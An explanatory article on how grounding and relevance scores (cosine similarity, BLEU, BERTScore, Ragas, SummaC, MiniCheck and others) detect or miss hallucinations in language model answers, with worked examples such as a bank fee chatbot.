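# Grounding and relevance checks for language model answers: how well similarity scores detect hallucination

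## What grounding and relevance checks are meant to catch

Developers use grounding checks and relevance checks to screen language model answers for hallucinations, which are fluent but false or unsupported statements. Both checks score answers automatically. A relevance check estimates whether an answer addresses the question, and a grounding check estimates whether a set of source documents supports the answer. Some products block any answer that scores too low.

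When a customer asks a bank's chatbot about a fee, the software has seconds to show the model's answer or withhold it, and no correct answer to compare it with. Grounding and relevance scores exist to help in this situation. *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a toolkit for scoring such systems, is designed for developers, who usually have neither reference answers nor human ratings. The checks therefore have to work from the question, the model's answer and often the documents that the model was supposed to answer from.

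### Accuracy, grounding and relevance

Factual accuracy is whether a statement is true, regardless of what any document says. Grounding is whether the supplied source documents support the answer. Researchers and vendors also call grounding "faithfulness" or "groundedness"; the software-quality site arc42 lists the wordings used by Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Answer relevance is whether the answer addresses the question, whether or not it is true.

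Kenthapadi, Sameki and Taly (2024), in *Grounding and Evaluation for Large Language Models*, distinguish accuracy from grounding. A claim is factually accurate if it agrees with commonly accepted knowledge of the world, and grounded if it agrees with a chosen set of documents, such as the medical articles that a healthcare company considers authoritative. A claim with good evidence elsewhere is still ungrounded if it disagrees with the chosen documents. Relevance is separate from both. Es and colleagues deliberately leave truth out of their relevance score and penalise incomplete or padded answers.

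An example from AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, the documentation for Amazon's commercial check, illustrates the differences. In the source document, London is the capital of the UK and Tokyo is the capital of Japan, and the user asks for the capital of Japan. The first four rows below use Amazon's answers. The fifth adds a case, not on Amazon's page, in which the source contains an error.

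| What the source gives as Japan's capital | Answer | Grounded? | Relevant? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | The capital of Japan is Tokyo. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tokyo | The capital of Japan is London. | No | Yes | No |
| Tokyo | The capital of UK is London. | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tokyo | It is raining outside. | No | No | Depends on the weather |
| Kyoto (an error) | The capital of Japan is Kyoto. | Yes | Yes | No |

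Even perfect grounding and relevance checks would pass the Kyoto answer, because they compare it only with the source and the question. In practice, the faulty source is more likely to be last year's fee schedule than a text that names the wrong capital, but the checks would still pass an answer that repeats its error.

An answer can also be true without being supported by the source. Suppose the model answers that the capital of Japan is Tokyo, which hosted the 1964 Summer Olympics. Both statements are true, but the source doesn't mention the Olympics, and AWS counts any new information in an answer as ungrounded.

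### Two meanings of hallucination

The word "hallucination" covers both failures, and its meaning has shifted. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace it to research on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original sentence. Researchers on summarisation then applied it to any passage of a summary that the article did not support, even if the passage was correct. As models began to answer questions without a source document, many papers came to use the word for false statements about the world.

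Liu and colleagues use an example to show how much these readings differ. A model is given a passage in which Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a user asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. A summarisation researcher might well count this as a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher on general question answering might not, because it is true.

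Alansari and Luqman (2025), in the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination*, define hallucination as fluent content that is "factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence". Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, propose counting only output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or with the text supplied to it, whether or not it is factually correct. For example, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 might be asked in late 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics were held, and answer Tokyo. The answer is false, because Paris had hosted the Games that summer, but they don't count it as a hallucination because it matches the training data. They also describe a true answer that they do count as a hallucination. A document places the 2024 Games on Mars, the user asks where they took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris.

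The broad usage, in which hallucination means output that is false or unsupported, is the common one. It is workable only if each study makes clear which of the two it counted. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, write the two criteria out formally. Let R be a reference text and c any single claim in an answer, and let R ⊨ c mean that R gives sufficient evidence for c. Then:

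- by the test of support, an answer is a hallucination if it contains at least one claim c for which R ⊨ c does not hold;
- by the test of truth, an answer is a hallucination if R contradicts at least one of its claims, or if at least one specific claim in it (a date, a name, a number) is untrue.

The tests agree on a correct answer with no added detail, a wrong answer that contradicts the reference, and a correct answer with a false detail attached. They disagree when a correct answer includes a true detail that the reference lacks, as in the example of Tokyo and its Olympics. Confusing the two tests leads to measurable errors. Valjakka and colleagues had the language model GPT-5.4 label 300 answers and compared its labels with human judgements of factual correctness. The model wrongly marked 110 answers as hallucinations when instructed to check for support, and 20 when instructed to check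 for truth.

### How software finds sources and compares texts

Many systems get their source documents by retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which Lewis, Perez and colleagues introduced in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). They split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. For each question, a search component picked out the handful that matched best, and a language model wrote an answer from the question and those passages. On one set of test questions, the system answered correctly 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained the correct answer, so it was also drawing on what it had learned in training. Kenthapadi and colleagues warn that a model may also depart from its documents when they conflict with what it has learned, which is one reason to check the answer after retrieval.

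The search component in RAG relies on embeddings, and so do many similarity scores. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts on similar subjects have embeddings that lie close together. Embeddings are useful because they are quick to compare. Reimers and Gurevych (2019) report in *Sentence-BERT* that BERT, a language model of the time, needed about 65 hours to find the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences, because it had to read the two sentences of each pair together, which meant about 50 million runs. Their modified model turned each sentence into an embedding once and then compared the embeddings, which took about five seconds.

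The usual comparison is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. For embeddings a and b it is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but two invented ones with three entries each are enough to show the arithmetic. Let a = (1, 2, 2) and b = (2, 1, 2).

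- The products of matching entries are 2, 2 and 4, so a · b = 8.
- The length of a is √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3, and the length of b is √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3.
- The cosine similarity is 8 / (3 × 3) ≈ 0.89, which corresponds to an angle of about 27 degrees.

A value of 1 means that the two embeddings point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are perpendicular. Only direction counts, so doubling every entry of b would leave the result at 0.89, as would swapping a and b. When a developer compares the embedding of a question with that of its answer, the result is a prompt-answer similarity score, which measures how alike the two texts are without using any source document.

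Grounding checks must test support in one direction, from document to answer, because a document can support a short answer without the answer supporting everything in the document. Entailment models do this by reading a premise and a hypothesis and assigning one of three labels, a classification task called natural language inference (NLI). The instructions to human annotators in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) define the labels strictly. "Entailment" means that the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, "contradiction" that it is definitely false, and "neutral" that the premise does not settle the matter. The models learn from labelled examples, and *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the first very large collection, 570,000 sentence pairs that people wrote in a task based on image captions.

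With Amazon's source as the premise, an entailment model should label "The capital of Japan is Tokyo" as entailment, "The capital of Japan is London" as contradiction and "It is raining outside" as neutral. It should also label "The capital of UK is London" as entailment, because the task doesn't involve relevance to the question. Some answers, however, make sense only with the question. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, point out that the word "Paris" entails nothing about France unless we know the question was about France's capital.

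The labels correspond to an older division of hallucinations. Many papers call a statement intrinsic if it contradicts its source and extrinsic if the source neither supports it nor rules it out. Alansari and Luqman note that extrinsic statements are often accurate. A check that flags every statement the source does not entail will flag both intrinsic and extrinsic ones.

### From a score to a decision

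Most checks return a score, and someone has to choose the threshold below which the check flags or blocks an answer. In AWS's example, a developer sets the threshold at 0.7 for both grounding and relevance, and the software treats any answer that scores below 0.7 on either as a hallucination. That rule would label "The capital of UK is London" a hallucination because of its low relevance, even though the answer is true and grounded.

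Two rates describe how a check performs at a given threshold. The detection rate, which some papers call recall or coverage, is the share of bad answers that the check flags. The false alarm rate is the share of good answers that it flags. The ten answers below, with invented scores, show how the two rates rise and fall together. In this example, "bad" means false, and a low score marks an answer as suspect.

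| Answer | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| In fact | true | true | false | true | true | true | false | true | false | false |

At a threshold of 0.7, the check flags G, H, I and J. It catches three of the four false answers, a detection rate of 75%, and wrongly flags one of the six true ones, a false alarm rate of 17%. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 removes the false alarm but reduces the detection rate to 50%. Catching C as well would require a threshold above 0.88. At 0.9, the detection rate reaches 100%, but the check also flags four of the six true answers.

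To compare checks without choosing a threshold, researchers often use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a check rates a randomly chosen bad answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen good one. With four false answers and six true ones, there are 24 such pairs. J and I score below all six true answers, G below five of them and C below two, so 19 pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 19/24, or 0.79. A check that assigned scores at random would get 0.5 on average, and a perfect one would get 1. Farquhar and colleagues reported an average AUROC of 0.790 for a method that asks a model the same question several times and measures how much the answers differ in meaning.

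A developer looking at a flagged answer needs to know the chance that it is false, which none of these figures gives. The detection rate is the chance that a false answer gets flagged. Doctors meet the same problem with medical tests. About 86% of men with prostate cancer test positive on the common PSA blood test, and *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* uses that figure to warn against concluding that a man who tests positive almost certainly has cancer. His chance of having cancer also depends on the false alarm rate and on how common the disease is among the people tested, as *Diagnostic tests performance indices* explains.

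The invented check's flags are much less reliable when false answers are rare. Four of the ten answers were false, and at a threshold of 0.7 three of the check's four flags were correct. It therefore caught three-quarters of the false answers and wrongly flagged one-sixth of the true ones. If it screened 1,000 answers at the same rates and only 40 were false, it would catch 30 of those and wrongly flag 160 of the 960 true answers. Only 16% of the 190 flagged answers would be false. Almost 99% of the 810 answers that passed would be true, but 96% of all the answers were true before screening.

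A developer who relies on such a score therefore needs to know how likely a low-scoring answer is to be wrong and how likely a high-scoring answer is to be right.

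## How prompt-answer similarity is scored

The automatic scores that need the least computation compare an answer only with its prompt. Some count shared words and others compare embeddings. Developers have used them to look for hallucinations, assuming that an answer less related to its question is more likely to be bad.

In an online course lesson taught with software from WhyLabs, a Seattle startup that sold monitoring tools for AI applications, the instructor defines a hallucination as an answer that may seem fine at first glance but is irrelevant or inaccurate. By that definition, a true answer is a hallucination if it doesn't address the question. The instructor scores a set of chatbot conversations for prompt-answer similarity and looks at the lowest-scoring answers first, treating them as the most likely hallucinations.

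### BLEU

The lesson starts with BLEU, a score that researchers developed to grade machine translation. It counts the word sequences that two texts share. Let p₁ be the fraction of the answer's words that also occur in the prompt, p₂ the same fraction for two-word sequences, and so on. The usual version goes up to four words:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP is a brevity penalty, which lowers the score if the answer is shorter than the prompt and otherwise equals 1. Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Japan?" and the answer is "The capital of Japan is Tokyo." Ignoring capital letters and punctuation, the counts are:

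| Sequence length | Sequences in the answer | Also in the prompt | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 6 | 5 | 0.83 |
| 2 words | 5 | 3 | 0.60 |
| 3 words | 4 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 4 words | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |

The product of the fractions is 0.083, and its fourth root is 0.54. Both texts have six words, so there is no length penalty. The false answer "The capital of Japan is London" gets the same score because the prompt contains neither city. The one-word answer "Tokyo" is correct but scores 0.

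Many of the conversations in the lesson had BLEU scores close to zero, and the highest were near 0.5. The instructor warns that BLEU scores are hard to compare across datasets. The paper that introduced BLEU reported values between 0.05 and 0.26, while others have reported values up to 0.8. A threshold that works for one chatbot may therefore not work for another.

### BERTScore

BERTScore looks for words with similar meanings instead of exact matches. A language model gives every word in both texts its own embedding, which depends on the surrounding words, so "bank" gets one embedding in "snow bank" and another in "savings bank". The software then computes the cosine similarity between every word of the prompt and every word of the answer, and keeps the best match for each word. Three figures come out:

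- precision, the average best match of the answer's words;
- recall, the average best match of the prompt's words (not the detection rate);
- F1, which combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Some versions give more weight to rare words. The table below shows an unweighted example, with invented cosines, for the prompt "Capital of Japan?" and the answer "Tokyo, Japan".

| Prompt word | Cosine with "Tokyo" | Cosine with "Japan" | Best match |
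|---|---|---|---|
| capital | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| of | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Japan | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Recall is the average best-match score for the prompt's words, which is 0.65. Precision is the same average for the answer's words. "Tokyo" scores 0.70 and "Japan" scores 0.95, so precision is 0.825 and F1 is 0.73. The answer is good, but the lack of any word in it resembling "of" lowers recall. A longer prompt has more words that may lack a counterpart in the answer.

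The instructor first flags answers with an F1 below 0.75, then suggests looking for a promising cut-off on the chart of scores and tries 0.6. The low-scoring answers include two good ones. In one, the chatbot replies "moo" to a long prompt involving a cow. "Moo" is related to "cow", but a single word can't match a whole prompt. In the other, the user writes "hello" and the chatbot replies "How can I assist you today?" The instructor calls this reply perfectly valid, but it scores low because a greeting and an offer of help are about different things.

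Part of the problem is that BERTScore was built for a different comparison. Es and colleagues note that researchers have typically used it to compare a generated answer with one or more reference answers. A low score suggests that the answer differs from one known to be good. A prompt can't serve as a reference answer because a question normally leaves out the fact that the answer has to supply. For example, "What is the capital of Japan?" contains nothing to check "Tokyo" or "London" against.

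### Whole-text similarity in LangKit and LLM Guard

A more advanced method gives each text a single embedding and takes the cosine similarity between the two. LangKit, WhyLabs' open-source toolkit for monitoring language models, includes this as a metric called response.relevance_to_prompt. According to WhyLabs' *LLM Monitoring Modules*, LangKit embeds the prompt and the response with a small public model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2. WhyLabs interprets a higher score as a more relevant response.

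LLM Guard, an open-source security toolkit from Protect AI, uses the same calculation to decide whether an output is valid. Protect AI's *Relevance Scanner* explains that the software embeds the prompt and the output, by default with a model called bge-base-en-v1.5, and compares their cosine similarity with a threshold, which is 0.5 in the sample code. The scanner returns its verdict along with a risk score. In Protect AI's benchmarks on a short input, average times ranged from 36 to 161 milliseconds, depending on the machine and the software used to run the model.

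Both companies illustrate their scores with the same example. The prompt asks for the primary function of the mitochondria in a cell, and the answer is that the Eiffel Tower is a renowned landmark in Paris. LLM Guard should reject this answer because it is irrelevant, even though it is true. Both companies claim only that their scores measure relevance. A confident but wrong account of what mitochondria do would be a harder and more realistic test.

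WhyLabs made a broader claim for LangKit as a whole, listing hallucinations on its product page among the problems the toolkit helps to "detect and prevent", next to toxic language, data leaks and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. But LangKit had a separate feature for hallucinations, response_hallucination. According to a feature request on GitHub, it used a language model to generate additional answers and check them for consistency. In marketing its paid platform, WhyLabs likewise promised to flag responses that failed consistency checks or lacked support in the retrieved documents, and did not mention similarity to the prompt. The course lesson therefore makes a stronger claim for prompt-answer similarity than WhyLabs made in its product descriptions.

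Neither toolkit is a safe choice for a new system. WhyLabs announced on its website that it was "discontinuing operations", and its founders went to work at Apple, according to GeekWire's *Founders at Seattle startup WhyLabs join Apple following under the radar acquisition*. WhyLabs released its monitoring platform as open source in January 2025, but said it would accept no outside contributions and could not make changes on request. LangKit is still available for download, and in November 2026 the newest version listed on WhyLabs' *LangKit* page was 0.0.35.

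LLM Guard's last release, version 0.3.16, dates from May 2025, and Protect AI says it no longer maintains the project, as Cankurt reports in *LLM Guard*. The code repository became read-only on July 9, 2026, according to *LLM Guard Is Archived*, by Ben of Grepture, a company that sells a competing product. The package still installs, so some systems may keep using the scanner for years, and any developer can reproduce the calculation in a few lines of code.

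### Comparing several answers to the same prompt

After trying BLEU and BERTScore, the instructor recommends comparing answers with each other instead. A prompt and its answer always differ somewhat, so a low score may only reflect that one is a prompt and the other an answer. When several answers to the same prompt differ, the model is more likely to be the cause. One version in the lesson averages the cosine similarity between the first answer and each of two others. Most conversations scored between 0.7 and 1. In another version, a language model rates the consistency of the three answers. One prompt asked for a translation of some code into "Parker", a programming language that does not exist. The chatbot refused once and otherwise produced versions of the code that looked very different, and the consistency rating was 0.00. The instructor also found false alarms where the answers reasonably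 varied because users had asked for sample data, such as a credit card format.

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) developed this alternative in *SelfCheckGPT*. They reasoned that a model tends to repeat facts it has learned, while invented details change from one answer to the next. Their software generates 20 further answers to the same prompt. For each sentence of the original answer, it uses BERTScore to find the most similar sentence in each of the 20. It then averages those 20 scores and subtracts the result from 1, so a high score marks a likely hallucination. They tested the method on 238 Wikipedia-style passages by GPT-3, mostly about individual people, in which human annotators had judged 73% of the sentences factually inaccurate. Passage scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.58 using BERTScore, 0.74 using an entailment model and 0.78 using a language model as judge. Using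 four extra answers instead of 20 reduced the last figure only to 0.76. The method still takes several times as much computation as a single answer, and it misses any error that the model repeats every time. NVIDIA's guardrail software includes a similar check, described in *nemoguardrails.library.hallucination.actions*, and a toolkit documented in CVS Health's *Claim-QA Uncertainty Quantification (Long-Text)* offers both BERTScore and cosine similarity for comparing answers.

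### Ragas answer relevance

The Ragas toolkit keeps the comparison with the prompt but deals with the mismatch between questions and answers in another way. It turns the answer back into questions, so that the embeddings being compared all belong to questions. Es and colleagues compute the score in four steps:

1. Give a language model the answer, without the original question, and ask it to write a question that the answer would fit.
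2. Repeat this to get n questions, q₁ to qₙ.
3. Embed the generated questions and the original question q, and take the cosine between q and each generated question.
4. Average the cosines.

As a formula:

AR = (1/n) × [sim(q, q₁) + … + sim(q, qₙ)]

where AR is answer relevance and sim is the cosine similarity of the two questions' embeddings. The default is three generated questions, according to Ragas' *Response Relevancy*, the toolkit's documentation for the score.

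Suppose a bank customer asks, "What is the fee for an overseas transfer?" The chatbot answers, "An overseas transfer costs $15 and usually arrives within two days." The generated questions and their cosines might be as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Generated question | Cosine with the customer's question |
|---|---|
| How much does an overseas transfer cost? | 0.92 |
| What does the bank charge for sending money abroad? | 0.88 |
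| How long does an overseas transfer take? | 0.60 |

The score is (0.92 + 0.88 + 0.60) / 3 = 0.80. The third question lowers it because the answer includes a delivery time that the customer didn't ask about. Other padding would lower the score in the same way.

Incomplete answers score lower for a similar reason. In an example from the Ragas documentation, a user asks where France is and what its capital is, and receives the answer "France is in western Europe." All three generated questions are about the country's location, so they match only half of the user's question.

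Now suppose the bank charges $25. The answer is false, but the score should stay at about 0.80, because a model given "$15" will still generate questions about the cost of a transfer, and these don't depend on the amount. Es and colleagues intended the score not to measure whether an answer is true, and the current documentation still describes it that way. Ragas has a separate faithfulness score that compares an answer with its source documents.

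Even a direct and complete answer may score below 1. In the documentation's example, the user asks, "When was the first super bowl?" and the answer gives the correct date, January 15, 1967, but scores 0.917. The score depends on which model writes the questions and which model embeds them. Es and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo and OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 embedding model, while the documentation's example uses GPT-4o mini and a newer embedding model. A developer who changes either model can't assume that an old threshold still works.

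Evasive answers need special treatment, because a reply such as "I don't know" gives the model almost nothing from which to reconstruct a question. The steps in the Ragas documentation include no rule for them, but the software appears to have one. NomaDamas' *Response Relevancy*, the documentation for another toolkit that copies the core logic of the Ragas score, describes a rule that sets the score to 0 if the model flags every generation as noncommittal. An honest "I don't know" would then score 0, while an answer that confidently gave the wrong year for the first Super Bowl would probably score about 0.9. That ranking makes sense for a measure of relevance, but a hallucination filter that used it would block the cautious answer and pass the false one.

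The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) lists the Ragas score, as response relevancy, in its *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, with the same formula and the same default of three questions. The entry describes the score as a check on whether an answer is relevant to the user's intent. The catalogue carries a disclaimer that neither the OECD nor its member countries vet or endorse the listed metrics, so the listing is not evidence that the score detects untrustworthy answers.

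### Semantic divergence

The most elaborate of these methods compares the mix of topics in prompts and answers. *Prompt-Response Semantic Divergence Metrics for Faithfulness Hallucination and Misalignment Detection* (Halperin, 2025) is meant to catch answers that are both incorrect and arbitrary relative to the prompt, including any documents supplied with it. It therefore looks for departures from the input, whether or not the answer is factually true.

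The software first paraphrases the prompt in several ways and gets several answers to each version. In the experiments, Halperin used ten versions and four answers to each, or 40 answers per question. The software then splits all the prompts and answers into sentences, embeds each sentence and groups similar sentences into clusters, which serve as topics. Because prompt and answer sentences go into the same clusters, the software can calculate what share of each text falls under each topic.

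Two measures of distance follow. The first is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the topic shares P of the prompt and the topic shares A of the answers:

D(P, A) = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ aᵢ log₂(aᵢ / mᵢ)

Here pᵢ and aᵢ are the shares of topic i in the prompt and the answers, and mᵢ is the average of the two. The result is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the texts have no topic in common. If a prompt is split evenly between two topics and the answers cover only one of them, the result is 0.31. Halperin calculates the divergence separately for each version of the prompt and averages the results.

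The second measure, the Wasserstein distance W, ignores the clusters. It treats the prompt sentences and the answer sentences as two clouds of points and finds the least total movement that would turn one cloud into the other. This can register a shift in content even when the broad topics stay the same. The final score combines the two:

S = (0.7 × D + 0.3 × W) / H

H is the entropy of the prompt's topics, which grows as the prompt spreads more evenly over more topics. Dividing by H is meant to make simple and complex prompts more comparable. A high S is supposed to signal a higher risk of hallucination.

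Halperin tested the method on seven prompts with GPT-4o, in one set of three and another of four.

| Set | What the prompt asked for | Score S |
|---|---|---|
| First | Ethical dilemmas in an imagined future society | 0.59 |
| First | The plot of *Hamlet*, arranged by theme | 0.33 |
| First | A summary of the Hubble Space Telescope, about 150 words | 0.29 |
| Second | A summary of the Hubble Space Telescope, about 100 words | 0.19 |
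| Second | Trends in AI and a forecast of their effects | 0.16 |
| Second | A comparison of the economists Keynes and Hayek | 0.14 |
| Second | The influence of quantum chromodynamics on Baroque music | 0.11 |

In the first set, the score rose as the task became more speculative, as Halperin had predicted. The last prompt in the second set had a deliberately false premise. It asked for an account of how quantum chromodynamics, a twentieth-century theory of quarks, influenced J. S. Bach, and for the name of a fictional theorist with a date between 1700 and 1780. Halperin counts any coherent answer to this prompt as a hallucination, yet the prompt received the lowest score of all seven.

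The trap prompt would have scored lowest even without the division by H. Its combined distance before the division was 0.284, the lowest of the four prompts in its set; the Hubble summary's was 0.363. Dividing by its entropy, 2.585, the highest of the four, lowered the score further. GPT-4o had answered the nonsensical question in much the same way each time and had stayed on the topics in the prompt. Halperin concludes that the method measures "semantic instability, not factual correctness", and suggests that a very low score can reveal a confident fabrication if someone already knows that the prompt is nonsensical.

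The two Hubble prompts both ask for a factual summary of the same telescope, but their scores are 0.29 and 0.19, so a threshold of 0.25 would flag one and pass the other. Halperin accepts that no fixed threshold will suit every kind of task, and recommends calibrating the method in each field on questions and answers that people have already labelled. Seven prompts are also far too few to estimate a detection rate or a false alarm rate.

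To separate the cases better, Halperin also measures how much the answers introduce topics that are rare or absent in the prompt. Fabrications like the one about Baroque music score low on both measures, and so do simple correct answers that stay close to the question. Halperin proposes asking another language model whether the prompt was trivial and, if it was not, treating the answer as a possible fabrication.

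## How an answer is checked against source documents

A grounding check has an advantage over comparing the answer with the prompt, because the source documents usually contain the correct information. If a bank's fee schedule lists $25 for an overseas transfer and a chatbot tells a customer $15, software that checks the answer against the schedule could catch the error, depending on how it compares the two texts.

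Developers commonly check an answer in one of four ways: they match each answer sentence to the most similar source sentence, run an entailment model, split the answer into separate claims and check each one, or use a model trained or prompted to judge support directly. The invented answer below has one wrong number, the fee, and shows how these methods differ.

| Sentence | Fee schedule | Chatbot's answer |
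|---|---|---|
| 1 | An overseas transfer costs $25 and usually arrives within two days. | An overseas transfer costs $15 and usually arrives within two days. |
| 2 | Customers can request a transfer online or at any branch. | You can request a transfer online or at a branch. |
| 3 | Transfers within the country are free. | Transfers within the country are free. |

### Matching sentences by similarity

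The simplest design uses embeddings, like the whole-text similarity scores, but compares the answer with the source instead of the prompt. Sudjianto, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Calibrated Automated Testing and Validation of Generative Language Models*, describe a version for banks:

1. Split the source and the answer into sentences and embed each one.
2. For each answer sentence, compute the cosine similarity with every source sentence and keep the highest value.
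3. Average these values to get the grounding score.
4. Treat the answer sentence with the lowest value as the most likely hallucination.

As a formula:

G = (1/k) × [m(a₁) + … + m(aₖ)]

where k is the number of sentences in the answer and m(aᵢ) is the highest cosine between answer sentence aᵢ and any source sentence.

For the bank's answer, the three values might be 0.97, 0.92 and 1.00 (invented figures), which average 0.96. The false sentence scores high because it copies the source except for one figure. Sentence 2 is correct but scores lowest because it is a paraphrase, so a reviewer following step 4 would look at the wrong sentence. This design should work better on an answer that includes a subject the source doesn't cover, such as mortgage rates.

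The check takes very little computation because the software runs a small embedding model once per sentence and can embed the source documents in advance. Sudjianto and colleagues also value its transparency, since a bank's reviewers can see which source sentence produced each score. They are wary of using a language model as judge in a regulated industry because its reasoning is hard to inspect and it may make the same errors as the model it grades.

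One recommendation is to calibrate the scores on a sample of human judgements, so that a raw score of 0.96 becomes an estimated probability that a person would call the answer grounded. Calibration makes the scores easier to interpret, but the usual methods never reverse the order of two scores, so a false sentence that scored higher than a true one can't score lower afterwards.

### Asking whether the source entails each sentence

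An entailment model can replace cosine similarity. It estimates how likely one text is to follow from another, so it should treat a sentence containing $15 and one containing $25 as incompatible even if their wording is otherwise the same.

*SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) introduced a widely used version for checking summaries. It pairs every sentence of the document with every sentence of the summary and runs the entailment model on each pair. The table shows the entailment probabilities for the paper's example, which has a four-sentence document and a three-sentence summary.

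| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| **Highest** | **0.98** | **0.99** | **0.04** |

The simpler of their two methods keeps the highest value in each column and averages the three, which gives 0.67. The low value for the third sentence correctly indicates that nothing in the document supports it. When Laban and colleagues gave the same model the whole document and summary at once, it output an entailment probability of 0.91 and missed the unsupported sentence. They attribute such failures to entailment models being trained mostly on pairs of single sentences.

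The highest score can be a fluke, so the other method uses all the scores for each summary sentence. It sorts them into 50 bins and uses a small trained layer to turn the resulting histogram into one number.

A perfect entailment model would give sentence 1 of the bank's answer a value near 0 and the other two sentences values near 1. The average would again be about 0.67, but the lowest value would identify the sentence with the wrong fee. It would not show that the fee was the problem, because the sentence also contains a correct delivery time.

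Checking each sentence of a four-sentence answer against each sentence of a 50-sentence document takes 200 model runs, although each run uses a small model. Sudjianto and colleagues describe a variant that checks each answer sentence against the entire source at once. It would need only four runs here, but it brings back the long inputs that Laban and colleagues were trying to avoid.

### Splitting the answer into claims

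The Ragas faithfulness score uses smaller units than sentences. Es and colleagues give a language model the question and the answer and ask it to write one or more short statements for each sentence. They then give the model the source and the statements, and ask for a brief explanation and a yes-or-no verdict on each. The score is

F = V / S

where S is the number of statements and V is the number that the model judged to be supported. The bank's answer might produce five statements.

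| Statement | Supported? |
|---|---|
| An overseas transfer costs $15. | No |
| An overseas transfer usually arrives within two days. | Yes |
| A customer can request a transfer online. | Yes |
| A customer can request a transfer at a branch. | Yes |
| Transfers within the country are free. | Yes |

Four of the five statements are supported, so F = 0.8. The list of verdicts shows which statement is wrong, but the score gives the fee the same weight as the option of visiting a branch. The score also depends on how much else the chatbot wrote. F would be 0 if the answer had given only the wrong fee, and 0.9 if it had included five more correct statements.

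Ragas' *Faithfulness*, the toolkit's current documentation for the score, has a similar example. The source gives Einstein's date of birth as 14 March 1879, and the answer says that Einstein was born in Germany on 20 March 1879. One of the two statements is supported, so the score is 0.5. A threshold of 0.7 would block this answer and let the bank's through, although each has one wrong number.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *RT4CHART* with a stricter rule. They also split answers into claims, but their software flags the whole answer if even one claim fails. They tell the splitting model to preserve negations, quantities, times and expressions of doubt, because dropping any of these can change what a claim means. The software labels each claim as entailed by, contradicted by or absent from the source, and shows the relevant passage for the first two labels. For the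 bank's answer, a reviewer should see "$15" next to the line in the fee schedule that lists the fee as $25.

Splitting an answer into separate facts makes it more expensive to check. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) gives the example of biographies of 110 to 150 words, which each contain 26 to 41 facts. Comparing every fact with five documents takes 130 to 205 checks per biography. In the paper's experiments, splitting claims multiplied the cost by two to four without consistently improving accuracy. Yu and colleagues report a total cost of about one cent per answer with GPT-4o mini, a small and inexpensive OpenAI model. At that rate, checking a million answers a month would cost about $10,000.

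### Trained checkers and LLM judges

A developer can also give the whole task to an LLM judge, a general-purpose language model that receives the source, the answer and grading instructions. Es and colleagues tried a simple version as a comparison for Ragas, asking ChatGPT to rate faithfulness from 0 to 10. A judge can in principle detect any kind of error its instructions cover, including a wrong fee, and can explain its verdict. The main drawbacks are cost, delay and dependence on a model that its supplier may change.

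Trained checkers are smaller models that do only this task. MiniCheck reads one document and one sentence and returns a score between 0 and 1. The usual threshold is 0.5. If there are several documents, only one has to support the sentence. The model counts a sentence as unsupported whether the documents contradict it or just don't contain the fact.

Tang and colleagues trained the model partly on artificial examples because enough real errors are hard to collect and label. In one procedure, they started with a human-written claim and used GPT-3.5 to split it into facts. For each fact, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that supported it only when read together, and then a document that included all of these sentences. Removing one of them usually left a nearly identical document that no longer supported the claim. Training on such pairs teaches the model to check every fact and to combine information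 from different sentences. In another procedure, they removed sentences from real documents and recorded which claims the remaining text still supported.

MiniCheck's training set had only 35,000 examples, including 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset. Running the largest version of MiniCheck on a test set of 13,000 claims cost $0.24 in computing time. GPT-4 cost $107 for the same set, or $212 if it first split the claims, at 2024 prices. For the bank's answer, MiniCheck should mark sentence 1 as unsupported but would not identify which part of the sentence lacks support.

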